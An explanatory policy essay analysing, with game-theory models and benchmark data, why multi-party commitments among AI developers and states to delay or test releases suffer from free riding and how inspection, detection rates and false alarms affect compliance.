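# Monitoring compliance with AI commitments among many parties: the free-rider problem

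## What is the free-rider problem in a commitment among many parties?

A free-rider problem arises when everyone in a group would gain from something they can only produce together, but each has a reason to leave the work to the others. Standard examples are passengers who skip the fare and countries that keep polluting while their neighbours cut emissions. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and the states they work in, face a version of this problem whenever they promise one another to slow development, test more, or let outsiders inspect their work.

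Suppose five companies each have a new model almost ready for release. Three months of testing would show whether the models can help an amateur carry out serious cyberattacks. If all five wait, none loses ground to the others, and a disaster that would frighten customers and legislators away from the whole industry becomes less likely. A company that releases immediately while the other four test does even better, because it has the market to itself for three months and still gets most of the safety that the others' testing provides. All five can see this, but if they all release immediately, five untested models go on sale, nobody gains a lead, and everybody is worse off than if they had waited.

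The lower risk that comes from delaying a release is a public good. Once it exists, no party can shut others out of it (it is non-excludable), and one party's benefit leaves no less for the rest (it is nonrival). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* separates goods that people create by pooling resources from goods that they protect by holding back, as with limits on pollution. Delaying a release is an example of holding back. The philosopher Tim Juvshik, writing about the March 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause for six months, called AI the public good. That seems wrong, since companies sell access to AI and can refuse it to anyone who does not pay, but his argument works if the public good is safety instead. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that all frontier developers (companies that build models at or near the highest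 current capability) would benefit from avoiding an AI counterpart of the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, but that a purely self-interested firm would prefer the others to pay for the precautions.

A free rider is a party that benefits from others' restraint without doing its own share. A company may never promise to delay a release, which is a failure of participation, or it may promise to delay and then quietly release anyway, which is a failure of compliance, or a breach. These failures need different remedies, because inspectors can find breaches only among companies that joined the commitment.

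According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the free-rider problem tends to appear when each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member loses more by contributing than it gains from its own contribution, and one member's choice has little effect on what the others do. The last condition fits taxpayers in a city better than it fits five companies that watch each other's every release, because one developer's delay may well change what another does.

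### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

The tables below show the difference with just two parties, A and B, who each decide whether to delay a release for testing. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each party, with A's payoff first.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B delays | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | 8, 8 | 1, 10 |
| **A releases** | 10, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B delays, A gets 10 by releasing and 8 by delaying. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by delaying. Releasing is better for A whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so both release and each gets 2, when each could have had 8 if both had delayed. Trust doesn't solve the problem, because the more certain A is that B will delay, the more A expects to gain by releasing.

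**Assurance game**

| | B delays | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | 8, 8 | 1, 6 |
| **A releases** | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

Only one payoff has changed: releasing while the other waits now brings 6 instead of 10. These are the payoffs that FAO's *5.2 Co-ordinated contributions* uses for two fishermen who must each decide whether to hold back a boat. If B delays, A now prefers to delay as well (8 against 6). If B releases, A still prefers to release (2 against 1). Both outcomes are stable, in the sense that neither party gains by changing course alone, and which one the parties reach depends on what they expect of each other. Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will delay. A does better to delay when

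8*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*),

which holds whenever *p* is above 1/3. The game takes its name, as Heckathorn (1996) explains, from the fact that the mere assurance that others will cooperate is enough to motivate each player. It also works in reverse: if most members of a group expect few to take part, few will.

Researchers disagree about which table describes AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the usual prisoner's dilemma argument for racing, arguing that racing is not in a racer's own interest. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states racing towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) are in a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game, because such a race could end in war between great powers or in loss of control over the system. Much of this disagreement is about the top payoff, which is what a party gets by going ahead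 while the others hold back. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote when all three were at the developer OpenAI, tied that payoff to the advantage of being first to market. They allowed that the advantage may be weak, since latecomers can copy the leader's research, and expected it to matter most when the front-runners are close together. The other factors they thought favour cooperation also correspond to entries in the tables: trust (*p*), a high value for mutual restraint (the 8), a tolerable result for a party that holds back alone (the 1), and a bad result when everyone defects (the 2).

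### What monitoring changes

In the assurance game, parties mainly need information about each other. A party that can see the others waiting has no reason to break its own promise, and the information does not have to be very good, since *p* only has to exceed 1/3. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that checks on a superintelligence agreement could be far from perfect, because the required confidence falls as mutual restraint becomes more valuable relative to a race. For example, if mutual delay is worth 20 instead of 8 and nothing else changes, the threshold drops from 1/3 to 1/15. But this argument assumes that the parties are in an assurance game, which is disputed. A false alarm, meaning a finding of breach against a party that complied, may also push the others' confidence below their threshold. Askell and colleagues see value in a degree of forgiveness for this reason.

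In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, information alone doesn't give A a reason to comply. Even if A is certain that B is waiting, A still gains 2 points by releasing. If others discover a breach with probability *q* and then impose a penalty *F*, A complies when *q* × *F* exceeds 2. With a one-in-four chance of discovery, the penalty has to be larger than 8, which is as much as the whole value of mutual restraint. Better monitoring lets a smaller penalty suffice, but even perfect monitoring fails without a penalty. When the parties interact repeatedly, the others can penalize a breach by no longer holding back themselves, provided they notice it in time.

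It helps to distinguish monitoring, verification and enforcement. Monitoring is the regular collection of information about what parties do, such as a quarterly record of how many chips each company ran and for how long. Verification is the judgement, with stated confidence, of whether that record fits the promise. Enforcement is what happens to a party after a finding of breach. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use "verification mechanisms" more broadly, for any process or tool that gives one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, so their term includes monitoring. They leave out enforcement, which is sensible because an inspector may prove a breach and still have no power to act on it.

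### Promises, contracts, statutes and treaties

The available enforcement depends on the form of the commitment. A voluntary commitment is a public promise with no legal penalty. A company that breaks one can still lose credibility, but *The Manhattan Trap* counts that risk as a relatively weak commitment device. A contract binds only those who sign it, but a party to it can sue. A statute binds everyone within the legislature's jurisdiction, whether or not they agreed to it, but leaves foreign rivals free. A treaty binds the states that join it and usually reaches companies only through the laws those states then pass. No higher authority can compel states to comply, so a treaty on AI would have to be largely self-enforcing, meaning that each party would have to prefer keeping it, given what the others would do if it didn't.

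### Who can see what, and who can act

The parties to a commitment are developers and states, but several other actors hold information or leverage needed for the commitment. The table gives their usual position, though particular laws and contracts can strengthen or limit it.

| Actor | What it can see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Their own training runs, unreleased models, test results and incidents | Whether to train, test, release or withdraw a model |
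| Chip makers | Who buys AI chips from them, and how many | Sales, and any tracking features they build into the chips |
| Cloud providers | Who rents computing power, how much and for how long, though often not for what | Access to that computing power |
| External auditors and evaluators | What a developer agrees, or the law obliges it, to show them | Their own published findings |
| National governments, and regional authorities such as the European Union | What their laws let them demand; for states, also intelligence about foreign projects | Fines, licences, export controls and bans within their own jurisdiction |
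| International bodies | What member states declare, and the sites they open to inspectors | Little directly; they report, and member states decide |

Developers have by far the best view of a possible breach, and they are also the ones who would commit it. Everyone else has only partial information because, as Harack (2026) explains in *AI Verification*, companies fear that competitors will learn the ideas behind their lead, and states fear that other states will find weaknesses in their industry or armed forces. He writes that evaluators generally get only "black box" access, which lets them question a model and read its answers but not inspect its training data or inner workings. Publishing everything would not solve this, because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out, many of the relevant details should stay confidential and take expertise to interpret. It proposes giving auditors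 deep, secure access to non-public information and having them publish only their conclusions.

Tracking hardware can reveal something about a developer's activity without its cooperation. Scher and Thiergart expect that following AI chips from the factory onwards would be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips, whereas many small sites can be linked to train one large model. However, a chip count shows how much a party could do, not what it is doing. Information is also limited after a model goes on sale. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes monitoring at that stage as largely voluntary and fragmented. Governments have the strongest powers of the parties in the table, but they also have a conflict of interest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that a state can sign an agreement and secretly carry on through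 classified programmes or private companies.

### Restraint in a developer's own interest

The main objection to the free-rider framing is that it treats restraint as if it benefited only others. A developer whose model causes a catastrophe suffers from it too. Askell and colleagues add more ordinary reasons for care: customers pay less for products they believe are unsafe, courts award damages, accidents bring regulation, and employees care how their work affects other people. They analyse companies as if profit were the only motive because that is the worst case, but they say they do not find this assumption plausible.

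The objection is right about motives, but a stake in the risk does not by itself remove the free-rider problem, and can even create it. In the race game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both cut corners earn 2 points each per round, and two who both play safe earn 1. With these payoffs alone, both players would be content to race, and any harm would fall on outsiders. The dilemma appears when unsafe play builds up a risk to the player's own winnings. Over the whole game, two players who always play safe expect 59 points, while two who never do expect 68 points multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Once the risk of disaster passes about 13 per cent, both would do better by playing safe, even though cutting corners still earns more points in any single round.

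A firm's incentive to race depends on how large the risk is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can each race, pause or go at any speed in between, while safety research advances at a fixed pace slower than racing. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. At low risk, only racing is stable, and both firms earn more that way. At intermediate risk, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both stable, much as in the assurance game, and both firms would prefer to keep pace. In one worked example, the leader earns about 1.5 per cent less by slowing down than by racing at once if its rival never slows down. At high risk, all-out racing is no longer stable, because the leader gains from a brief slowdown even if its rival ignores it.

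*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, finds a similar pattern for two states. Two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. As the harm from losing control rises relative to the benefit of winning, the paper's states move from racing, to pausing if each trusts the other, to pausing regardless. In a lopsided case, the leader pauses out of caution and the laggard free rides by racing to catch up, even though disaster would hit both.

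Developers may also underrate their stake in preventing an AI disaster. Much of the harm would fall on people who are neither their customers nor their shareholders. Askell and colleagues also note that a company can't lose more than it is able to pay, so it has reason to discount the worst outcomes. A developer that sincerely wants safety can therefore still choose less of it than the public would.

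Secrecy further weakens self-interest as a reason for restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's basic model, each firm sees the other's progress immediately. They then suppose that a firm can hide its internal models until release. At intermediate risk, if disaster never becomes too likely however far the firms advance, mutual restraint survives only if the delay before discovery is short enough. If the delay is longer, a firm does better to race in secret, because it will have built a lasting lead by the time its rival responds. Both firms would still prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each now gains by breaking the promise while the other keeps it, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Placing evaluators inside the companies to report on unreleased models would shorten the delay, and Fudenberg and Koh conclude that the firms themselves can benefit from committing to such disclosure.

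## Why does restraint get harder to agree as parties are added?

Most of the games in the previous section had two players. A real commitment on AI would need the agreement of several companies and probably several governments, and there is an old argument that numbers alone make this harder. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that self-interested members of a large group won't contribute to a common good, even when they share an interest in it, unless somebody forces them to or offers contributors something that non-contributors don't get.

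Part of Olson's argument is that each member's share of a benefit shrinks as the group grows. Suppose a safety measure costs 10 and is worth 60 to an industry. Three equal companies would get 20 each, so any one of them would gain by paying for the measure alone. With ten companies, each would get only 6, which is less than the measure costs. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to provide some of the good by itself. In an intermediate group, nobody gains that much, but members notice whether any one of them contributes and may respond. In a very large group, nobody notices, so a member who holds back provokes no reaction. Large groups also cost more to organise.

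Adding members shrinks each member's share only if they are dividing a fixed benefit. Protection from an AI disaster is nonrival, meaning one company's protection doesn't reduce another's, so each company's gain from restraint could be the same in an industry of three or of thirty. If the number of companies matters for AI, there must be a reason other than shrinking shares, and environmental economics offers one.

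### A coalition that stops at four

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied treaties that no third party can enforce, covering shared resources. In one of his two models, the number of signatories, the terms they agree on and the behaviour of non-signatories all depend on one another. A simplified linear version with invented numbers shows how this works.

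In an example with 20 identical parties, each party that restrains itself lowers its own payoff by 10 and raises every party's payoff, including its own, by 3. A party that restrains itself alone therefore loses 7, so without an agreement no party does. If *k* parties restrain themselves, each of them gets 3*k* − 10, and each free rider gets 3*k*.

| Parties restraining | Each restraining party nets | Each free rider gets |
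|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 19 | 47 | 57 |
| 20 | 50 | – |

Suppose some of the parties form a coalition and decide together what is best for its members. A member that restrains itself loses 10 but gives every member, including itself, 3. The coalition chooses restraint only if the members' total gain exceeds 10, so it needs at least four members, who gain 12 in total, since three would gain only 9.

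A coalition of four is stable. If one member leaves, the remaining three no longer find restraint worthwhile and stop, so the leaver's payoff falls from 2 to 0. If an outsider joins, its payoff falls from 12 to 5. So four parties restrain and sixteen free-ride, even though all twenty can see that full cooperation would have brought each of them 50.

Larger coalitions fall apart because a member can leave without causing the rest to abandon restraint. If all 20 parties restrain and one leaves, the other 19 continue because they still net 47 each, against 0 if they give up, and the leaver gets 57. The 19 could threaten to abandon restraint if anyone left, but the leaver would have little reason to believe them, since each would lose 47 by carrying out the threat. The four-party coalition holds together only because its members have so little to lose by dissolving it.

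In general, the size of the stable coalition is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. Here that ratio is 10/3, so the coalition has four members. Its size doesn't depend on the total number of parties, so as the group grows, the coalition stays at four and a growing share of the possible gain is lost.

| Parties in total | Free riders | Total gain with four restraining | Total gain if all restrain | Share achieved |
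|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 20 | 25 | 80% |
| 10 | 6 | 80 | 200 | 40% |
| 20 | 16 | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 40 | 36 | 440 | 4,400 | 10% |

The stable coalition gets smaller as the benefit of restraint grows. If each party's restraint gives everyone 6 instead of 3, two parties are enough to make restraint worthwhile, so the coalition shrinks to two. If the benefit is only 0.6, seventeen of the twenty join, but even full cooperation would leave each party only 2 better off. An agreement may therefore have many members because little was at stake.

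Barrett's other model lets the countries meet repeatedly, so they can punish a breach later. He requires the agreement to be renegotiation-proof, meaning roughly that when it is time to punish, the countries must not all prefer to forgive the cheat and start afresh. He draws much the same conclusion from both models, that when many countries share the resource, such agreements can achieve little more than the countries would without cooperating.

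States have nonetheless concluded more than a thousand multilateral environmental agreements, and nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, so the basic model is too pessimistic for at least some problems. In *Self-enforcing environmental agreements and international trade*, Eichner and Pethig report that the standard version supports no more than three signatories, while adding international trade can make the stable coalition significantly larger. They caution that a larger coalition helps only if it also changes what countries do. Vosooghi, Arvaniti and van der Ploeg drop the stability test used above, let countries differ from one another, and find that much larger climate coalitions can last. The number four therefore results from assuming that the parties are identical and that each considers only its own move, and it is not a forecast for AI. But the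 reason for the limit, that a member stays only if its leaving would make the others change course, does carry over.

The example also assumes that each party's restraint adds the same 3 whatever the others do. That suits harms that add up, such as fraud committed with many different models, but not a disaster that a single reckless developer could cause. Suppose instead that restraint still costs 10 and is worth 60 to each party, but only if all 20 restrain. A party then gains nothing by free riding, since one holdout destroys the benefit for itself too, and the parties are in an assurance game. Each will restrain if it thinks the chance that *all* the others will do so is above one in six. With one other party, that party need only be about 17 per cent likely to restrain. With four others who decide independently, each has to be about 64 per cent likely to restrain, and with nineteen others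 about 91 per cent. Adding parties therefore makes restraint harder to agree here too, but the obstacle is now doubt about the others, which good monitoring can reduce.

### Agreeing on terms

Barrett's four restraining parties net 2 each, while the free riders get 12. Every party would therefore like the coalition to exist without having to join it. The parties also have to settle who does what before there is an agreement to keep or break, and each has to satisfy people at home.

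Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international negotiation as a game on two levels. Negotiators look for a tentative agreement with each other, and each negotiator's constituents then decide whether to accept it, either by a formal vote or by whether they cooperate. Putnam calls the set of agreements that a negotiator's constituents would accept the "win-set". A deal is possible only where the win-sets overlap. Putnam mostly discusses two sides, but adding a party whose consent is necessary can shrink the overlap and can never enlarge it. If each government has a 90 per cent chance of getting a given treaty accepted at home, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them succeed is 59 per cent with five governments and 12 per cent with twenty. Many treaties avoid this problem by taking effect once a minimum number of states has ratified, but the states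 that failed to ratify can then free-ride.

A small win-set, meaning a narrow range of deals that a negotiator could get approved at home, makes agreement less likely but strengthens the negotiator's bargaining position. During the Panama Canal talks, the US Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that any treaty had to be acceptable to at least 67 senators. A government negotiating over AI could similarly say that any deal must be acceptable to its legislature, its armed forces or its leading developers. If every party tries this, there may be no agreement that all of them can sign.

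Domestic divisions can help too. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany promised extra public spending or tax cuts worth 1 per cent of national product, Japan promised to aim for 7 per cent growth, and the United States promised to free domestic oil prices. Putnam found that in each government a powerful minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and used the summit to get it. The governments kept nearly all their promises, even though Germany and Japan acted more than six months before President Carter decided on oil prices and could not have reversed their measures. Safety officials inside an AI company or a ministry might use an outside commitment in the same way.

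Putnam also distinguishes voluntary defection, where a party could keep its promise but prefers not to, from involuntary defection, where it can't. The US defected involuntarily when Congress refused to abolish a customs rule that American negotiators had agreed to give up in the Kennedy Round of trade talks. An inspector may see the same breach in either case, and a government that cheated on purpose has an incentive to blame its parliament.

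*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) combines the bargaining and enforcement stages in one model. Two states both prefer either of two deals to no deal, but disagree about which is better. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give in, and both lose the benefits of cooperation while they wait. Once one concedes, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen deal. If either detects the other cheating, both stop cooperating for good.

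A state keeps the deal if

*r*Δ ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*) / (*a* − *z*)].

Here *z* is what the state gets per year under the deal, *a* is what it gets per year while cheating, *c* is its yearly loss when nobody cooperates, and Δ is the time before the other side detects the cheating and responds. The discount rate *r* measures how much less the state values next year than this year. Patience (a low *r*) and quick detection (a low Δ) both make the deal easier to enforce. The right-hand side is smallest for the state that gets the least from the deal, so unequal deals break down more easily.

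Patience has the opposite effect on the bargaining. Let the benefits of cooperation add up to 1 per year, and let a state's share be *x* under the deal it prefers and *y* under the other. If neither side gives in at once, the expected wait is

(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]).

As *r* falls towards zero, the wait grows without limit, because a state that cares about the distant future gains more from a slightly better deal and loses less by conceding next year instead of today.

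To see how large the two effects can be, suppose the better share is 0.7 and the worse one 0.3, each state loses 0.5 a year without cooperation, and cheating brings 1.5. Lowering the discount rate from 10 to 5 per cent then raises the longest detection time at which the deal still holds from about five years to about ten, but it also raises the expected wait for a deal from two and a half years to five.

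AI developers or governments that think the next two or three years will decide everything are, in Fearon's terms, impatient, so only very fast detection would deter them from cheating. If states expect that no deal could be enforced, they have no reason to bargain seriously, so some credible means of monitoring may have to come before the talks. But a treaty expected to fix each country's share of computing power for decades would give everyone a strong reason to hold out for better terms. Fearon's model has only two states. With more, conceding becomes a kind of public good, since the party that gives way ends the delay for all the others but bears the loss alone.

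### More teams in a race

Without an agreement, the number of parties affects how carefully each one behaves. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), long before today's AI companies were competing.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety *s*, its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

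The easiest case to follow is the one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning, and also raises the chance of disaster if it would have won anyway. With many teams, a given team probably wouldn't have won, so the second effect shrinks while the first stays the same. The balance is at

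*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*, so it rises with the number of teams.

Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give the following risks when enmity is at its maximum and μ is 2, meaning that capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

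| What the teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Lower enmity helps a great deal. In the five-team case without information, halving it cuts the risk from 60 to 20 per cent.

As an exception to the general rule, adding teams makes the race safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With μ at 10 and maximum enmity, the risk falls from about 1.3 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

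In this model, information means knowledge of how capable the teams are. No team has promised anything, so the result about information isn't evidence against monitoring compliance. It does imply that an inspector who confirms that a company is keeping its promise should avoid revealing how close that company is to its rivals. The result also has an exception, because when enmity and μ are both low, a race in which every team knows every team's capability can be safer than one in which teams know only their own.

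The model's most extreme assumption is that one winner takes everything and the race then ends. AI companies have so far released one product after another, and customers have several to choose from. A developer that comes second in such a market loses much less than a losing team in the model, which should make it less willing to take risks. The model better fits a race to build one decisive system, though whether AI will develop that way is disputed.

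### How many parties count at the AI frontier?

Few companies build the most capable models. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its data for the end of May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 159, and the top models listed for Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 157. The margins of error overlap, so the order of the four is uncertain. Among Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored about 152, and models from Alibaba and Z.ai scored about 150. An earlier comparison by Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 came from the United States.

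These companies watch each other's releases, so they look like an intermediate group in Olson's terms. In the worked example, which uses invented numbers, an industry of exactly four companies would restrain itself completely. This is the best reason to think that AI is an easier case than climate change, where nearly two hundred countries matter.

Companies just behind the leaders make restraint harder to agree. Many of them publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters, so that anyone can download and run the models. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 index points, from January to May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. If the open-weight model must have the strictly higher score, the lag is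 six months. Epoch AI had estimated the lag at three months in October 2025, so the gap had not closed.

The gap may be longer than four months. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their makers tune them to the public ones, and that leading companies sometimes hold back their best models. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show.

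For commitments about dangerous capabilities, the overall score matters less than the lag in particular skills. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in the summer and found it four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. Earlier open-weight models had been six to ten months behind. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models. These findings are compatible, since a lag of about half a year can amount to a significant difference in capability.

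Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) makes the gap look more fragile. In May, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the American leaders on key benchmarks. But those benchmarks measure general capability rather than dangerous cyber skills, and the cyber tests by AISI and Epoch AI fit the lower end of his range fairly well.

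A lag of this size limits how long leaders can pause without losing their lead. If followers keep up their pace, a leader that is four months ahead keeps a one-month lead after a three-month pause but ends up two months behind after a six-month pause. The public also gains less from the pause after four months, because by then somebody else offers much the same capability, possibly as a download that nobody can withdraw. Followers can also do harm before they reach the frontier. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

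Even so, a leader today faces more pressure from the runner-up than from the followers further behind. When everyone's capability is public in the race model, the leader's level of safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, and at the AI frontier the runner-up scores nearly as high. If the leading companies agreed to hold back, their nearest free-riding competitor would be several months behind instead of a few weeks. That could give them time for a few months of testing, but not for a year-long pause.

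Followers might also slow down if the leaders did. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined, and examines whether companies with so much less can keep up by other means. One way is distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. To the extent that followers depend on it, a leader that stopped releasing models would deprive them of stronger models to learn from, and would lose less of its lead than the length of the pause suggests.

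The number of parties an agreement needs depends on what it is meant to prevent. A promise to test the world's most capable model before release could work with about four companies, all of them under US law. A promise to keep a given cyber capability out of criminals' hands for two years would also need the Chinese open-weight developers and anyone else who could reach that level in that time.

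## Why is a breach harder to detect with more parties and more levels of authority?

Once the necessary companies and governments have joined an agreement, each must repeatedly decide whether to keep it. The main penalty for a breach is the loss of future cooperation, which deters patient parties more than impatient ones, as in Fearon's model. A similar calculation shows how likely discovery has to be to deter a breach.

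### How much detection deters

Suppose a party earns *R* in every quarter in which it complies. If it cheats, it earns a larger sum *T* each quarter until inspectors find the breach, and nothing after that. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value to the party today of a payoff of 1 next quarter. Complying for good is then worth

*R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + … = *R* / (1 − δ).

Let *q* be the chance that inspectors find the breach in any one quarter. A cheat earns *T* now and, with probability 1 − *q*, faces the same prospects again next quarter. The value of cheating, *V*, therefore satisfies *V* = *T* + δ(1 − *q*)*V*, which gives *V* = *T* / [1 − δ(1 − *q*)]. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

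*q* ≥ (1 − δ)(*T* − *R*) / (δ*R*).

With *R* = 2 and *T* = 3, a party with δ = 0.9 complies if the chance of detection is at least about 6 per cent a quarter. Quite weak monitoring is therefore enough for this party, since at that rate a breach would last 18 quarters on average before being detected. A party with δ = 0.5 complies only if the chance is at least 50 per cent. If δ is below one third, even certain detection does not deter the party, because it still benefits from one quarter of cheating before anyone responds.

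Even a patient developer can have a low δ if it expects cooperation to break down soon. A developer that would normally have a δ of 0.9 might think there is a 45 per cent chance each quarter that somebody will gain a decisive lead, after which nobody's promises will matter. It should then count next quarter's benefits from cooperation at only 0.9 × 0.55, or about 0.5. If it also expects secret work to help it win that lead, *T* rises too. At δ = 0.5 and *T* = 4, only certain detection would deter it.

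The assumption that a cheat gets nothing after discovery makes the inspectors' task look too easy. A company that trained a forbidden model may still have the model, its staff and most of its customers. If it keeps earning 1 a quarter after discovery, the required detection rates double, to 11 per cent for the patient party and 100 per cent for the other.

### Spreading inspectors over more parties

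Suppose an inspectorate can carry out only one inspection a quarter. It picks the party at random, and the inspection always finds any breach by that party.

| Parties | Chance of detection for each | Deters at δ = 0.9 (needs 5.6%) | Deters at δ = 0.5 (needs 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | Yes | Just |
| 5 | 20% | Yes | No |
| 18 | 5.6% | Just | No |
| 20 | 5% | No | No |

The same budget can therefore police eighteen patient parties but only two that expect the race to end soon.

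Detection also depends on how the inspectorate divides its time among the parties. Avenhaus and Kilgour (2003), in *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, studied this problem for two inspected parties, with reference to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants. They found that the inspector should spread its effort when the early days of an inspection find the most, and concentrate on one party chosen at random when the later days do. For example, suppose ten inspector-days are enough to find any breach, but five days find only 25 per cent of breaches because the team spends most of that time learning how the site works. Splitting ten days equally between two companies gives each a 25 per cent chance of detection, while spending all ten on one company, chosen by coin toss, gives each a 50 per cent chance. In this example, a rule that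 every party must receive equal attention every quarter would halve deterrence. The IAEA lists a requirement not to discriminate between states among the limits on its safeguards, alongside limited money and limited powers of inspection.

The coin toss works only if the companies can't predict the result. They can know the odds, though, and an inspectorate may gain by publishing them. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) discusses this kind of leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it.

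Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) give a more general result in *Repeated Games with Many Players*. Cooperation is impossible if the amount of information a monitoring system can carry about the players' actions, divided by the number of players, is much smaller than the rate at which players discount the future. If their patience stays the same, the information therefore has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of players. In the 2021 version of the paper, random auditing, in which every player has the same chance of scrutiny in every period, came close to the best that any monitoring system could do.

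The budget may not be fixed. Members could pay dues, so that each new party funded its own inspection, and rival developers have their own reasons to watch each other. But budgets don't always grow with the workload. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC), a research organisation in Washington, commissioned Patrick Roberts of Virginia Tech to study the IAEA. According to NPEC's *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, he concluded that safeguards may already fall short in many cases, and will do so more often as more countries build nuclear plants, unless the agency is fundamentally reformed.

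### False alarms add up

Inspectors also raise false alarms. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) cites a figure of 5 per cent from the IAEA's glossary as the false-alarm rate to set. If every party complies and each faces an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one among *n* parties is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 10 per cent with two parties, 23 per cent with five and 64 per cent with twenty.

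False alarms are especially damaging if the parties respond to any apparent breach by abandoning the agreement. Even if everyone complied, a false alarm would end a two-party agreement after about ten rounds of inspection on average, and a twenty-party agreement after fewer than two.

Punishing only the accused party avoids the collapse, but false alarms still weaken deterrence, because a party that may lose its benefits even when it complies has less reason to comply. If *f* is the chance of a false alarm in each quarter, the detection rate needed for compliance rises by *f* × *T* / *R*. In the example with δ = 0.9, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent raises the required rate from about 6 to 13 per cent.

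Inspectors can demand stronger evidence before they accuse anyone, but they will then miss more breaches. To keep the chance of any false alarm among twenty parties at 5 per cent, they would have to cut the false-alarm rate for each party to about one in 390. If their measurement errors follow a bell curve and they previously caught 90 per cent of breaches, they would catch only about 55 per cent under the stricter standard.

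A detection rate therefore means little on its own. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, points out that an inspector could score a perfect record by declaring a violation every time. What an accusation is worth depends on three quantities, namely the chance of getting this evidence if the party cheated, the chance of getting it if the party complied, and how likely cheating seemed beforehand. The rule is

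odds of a breach after the evidence = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if guilty / chance of the evidence if innocent).

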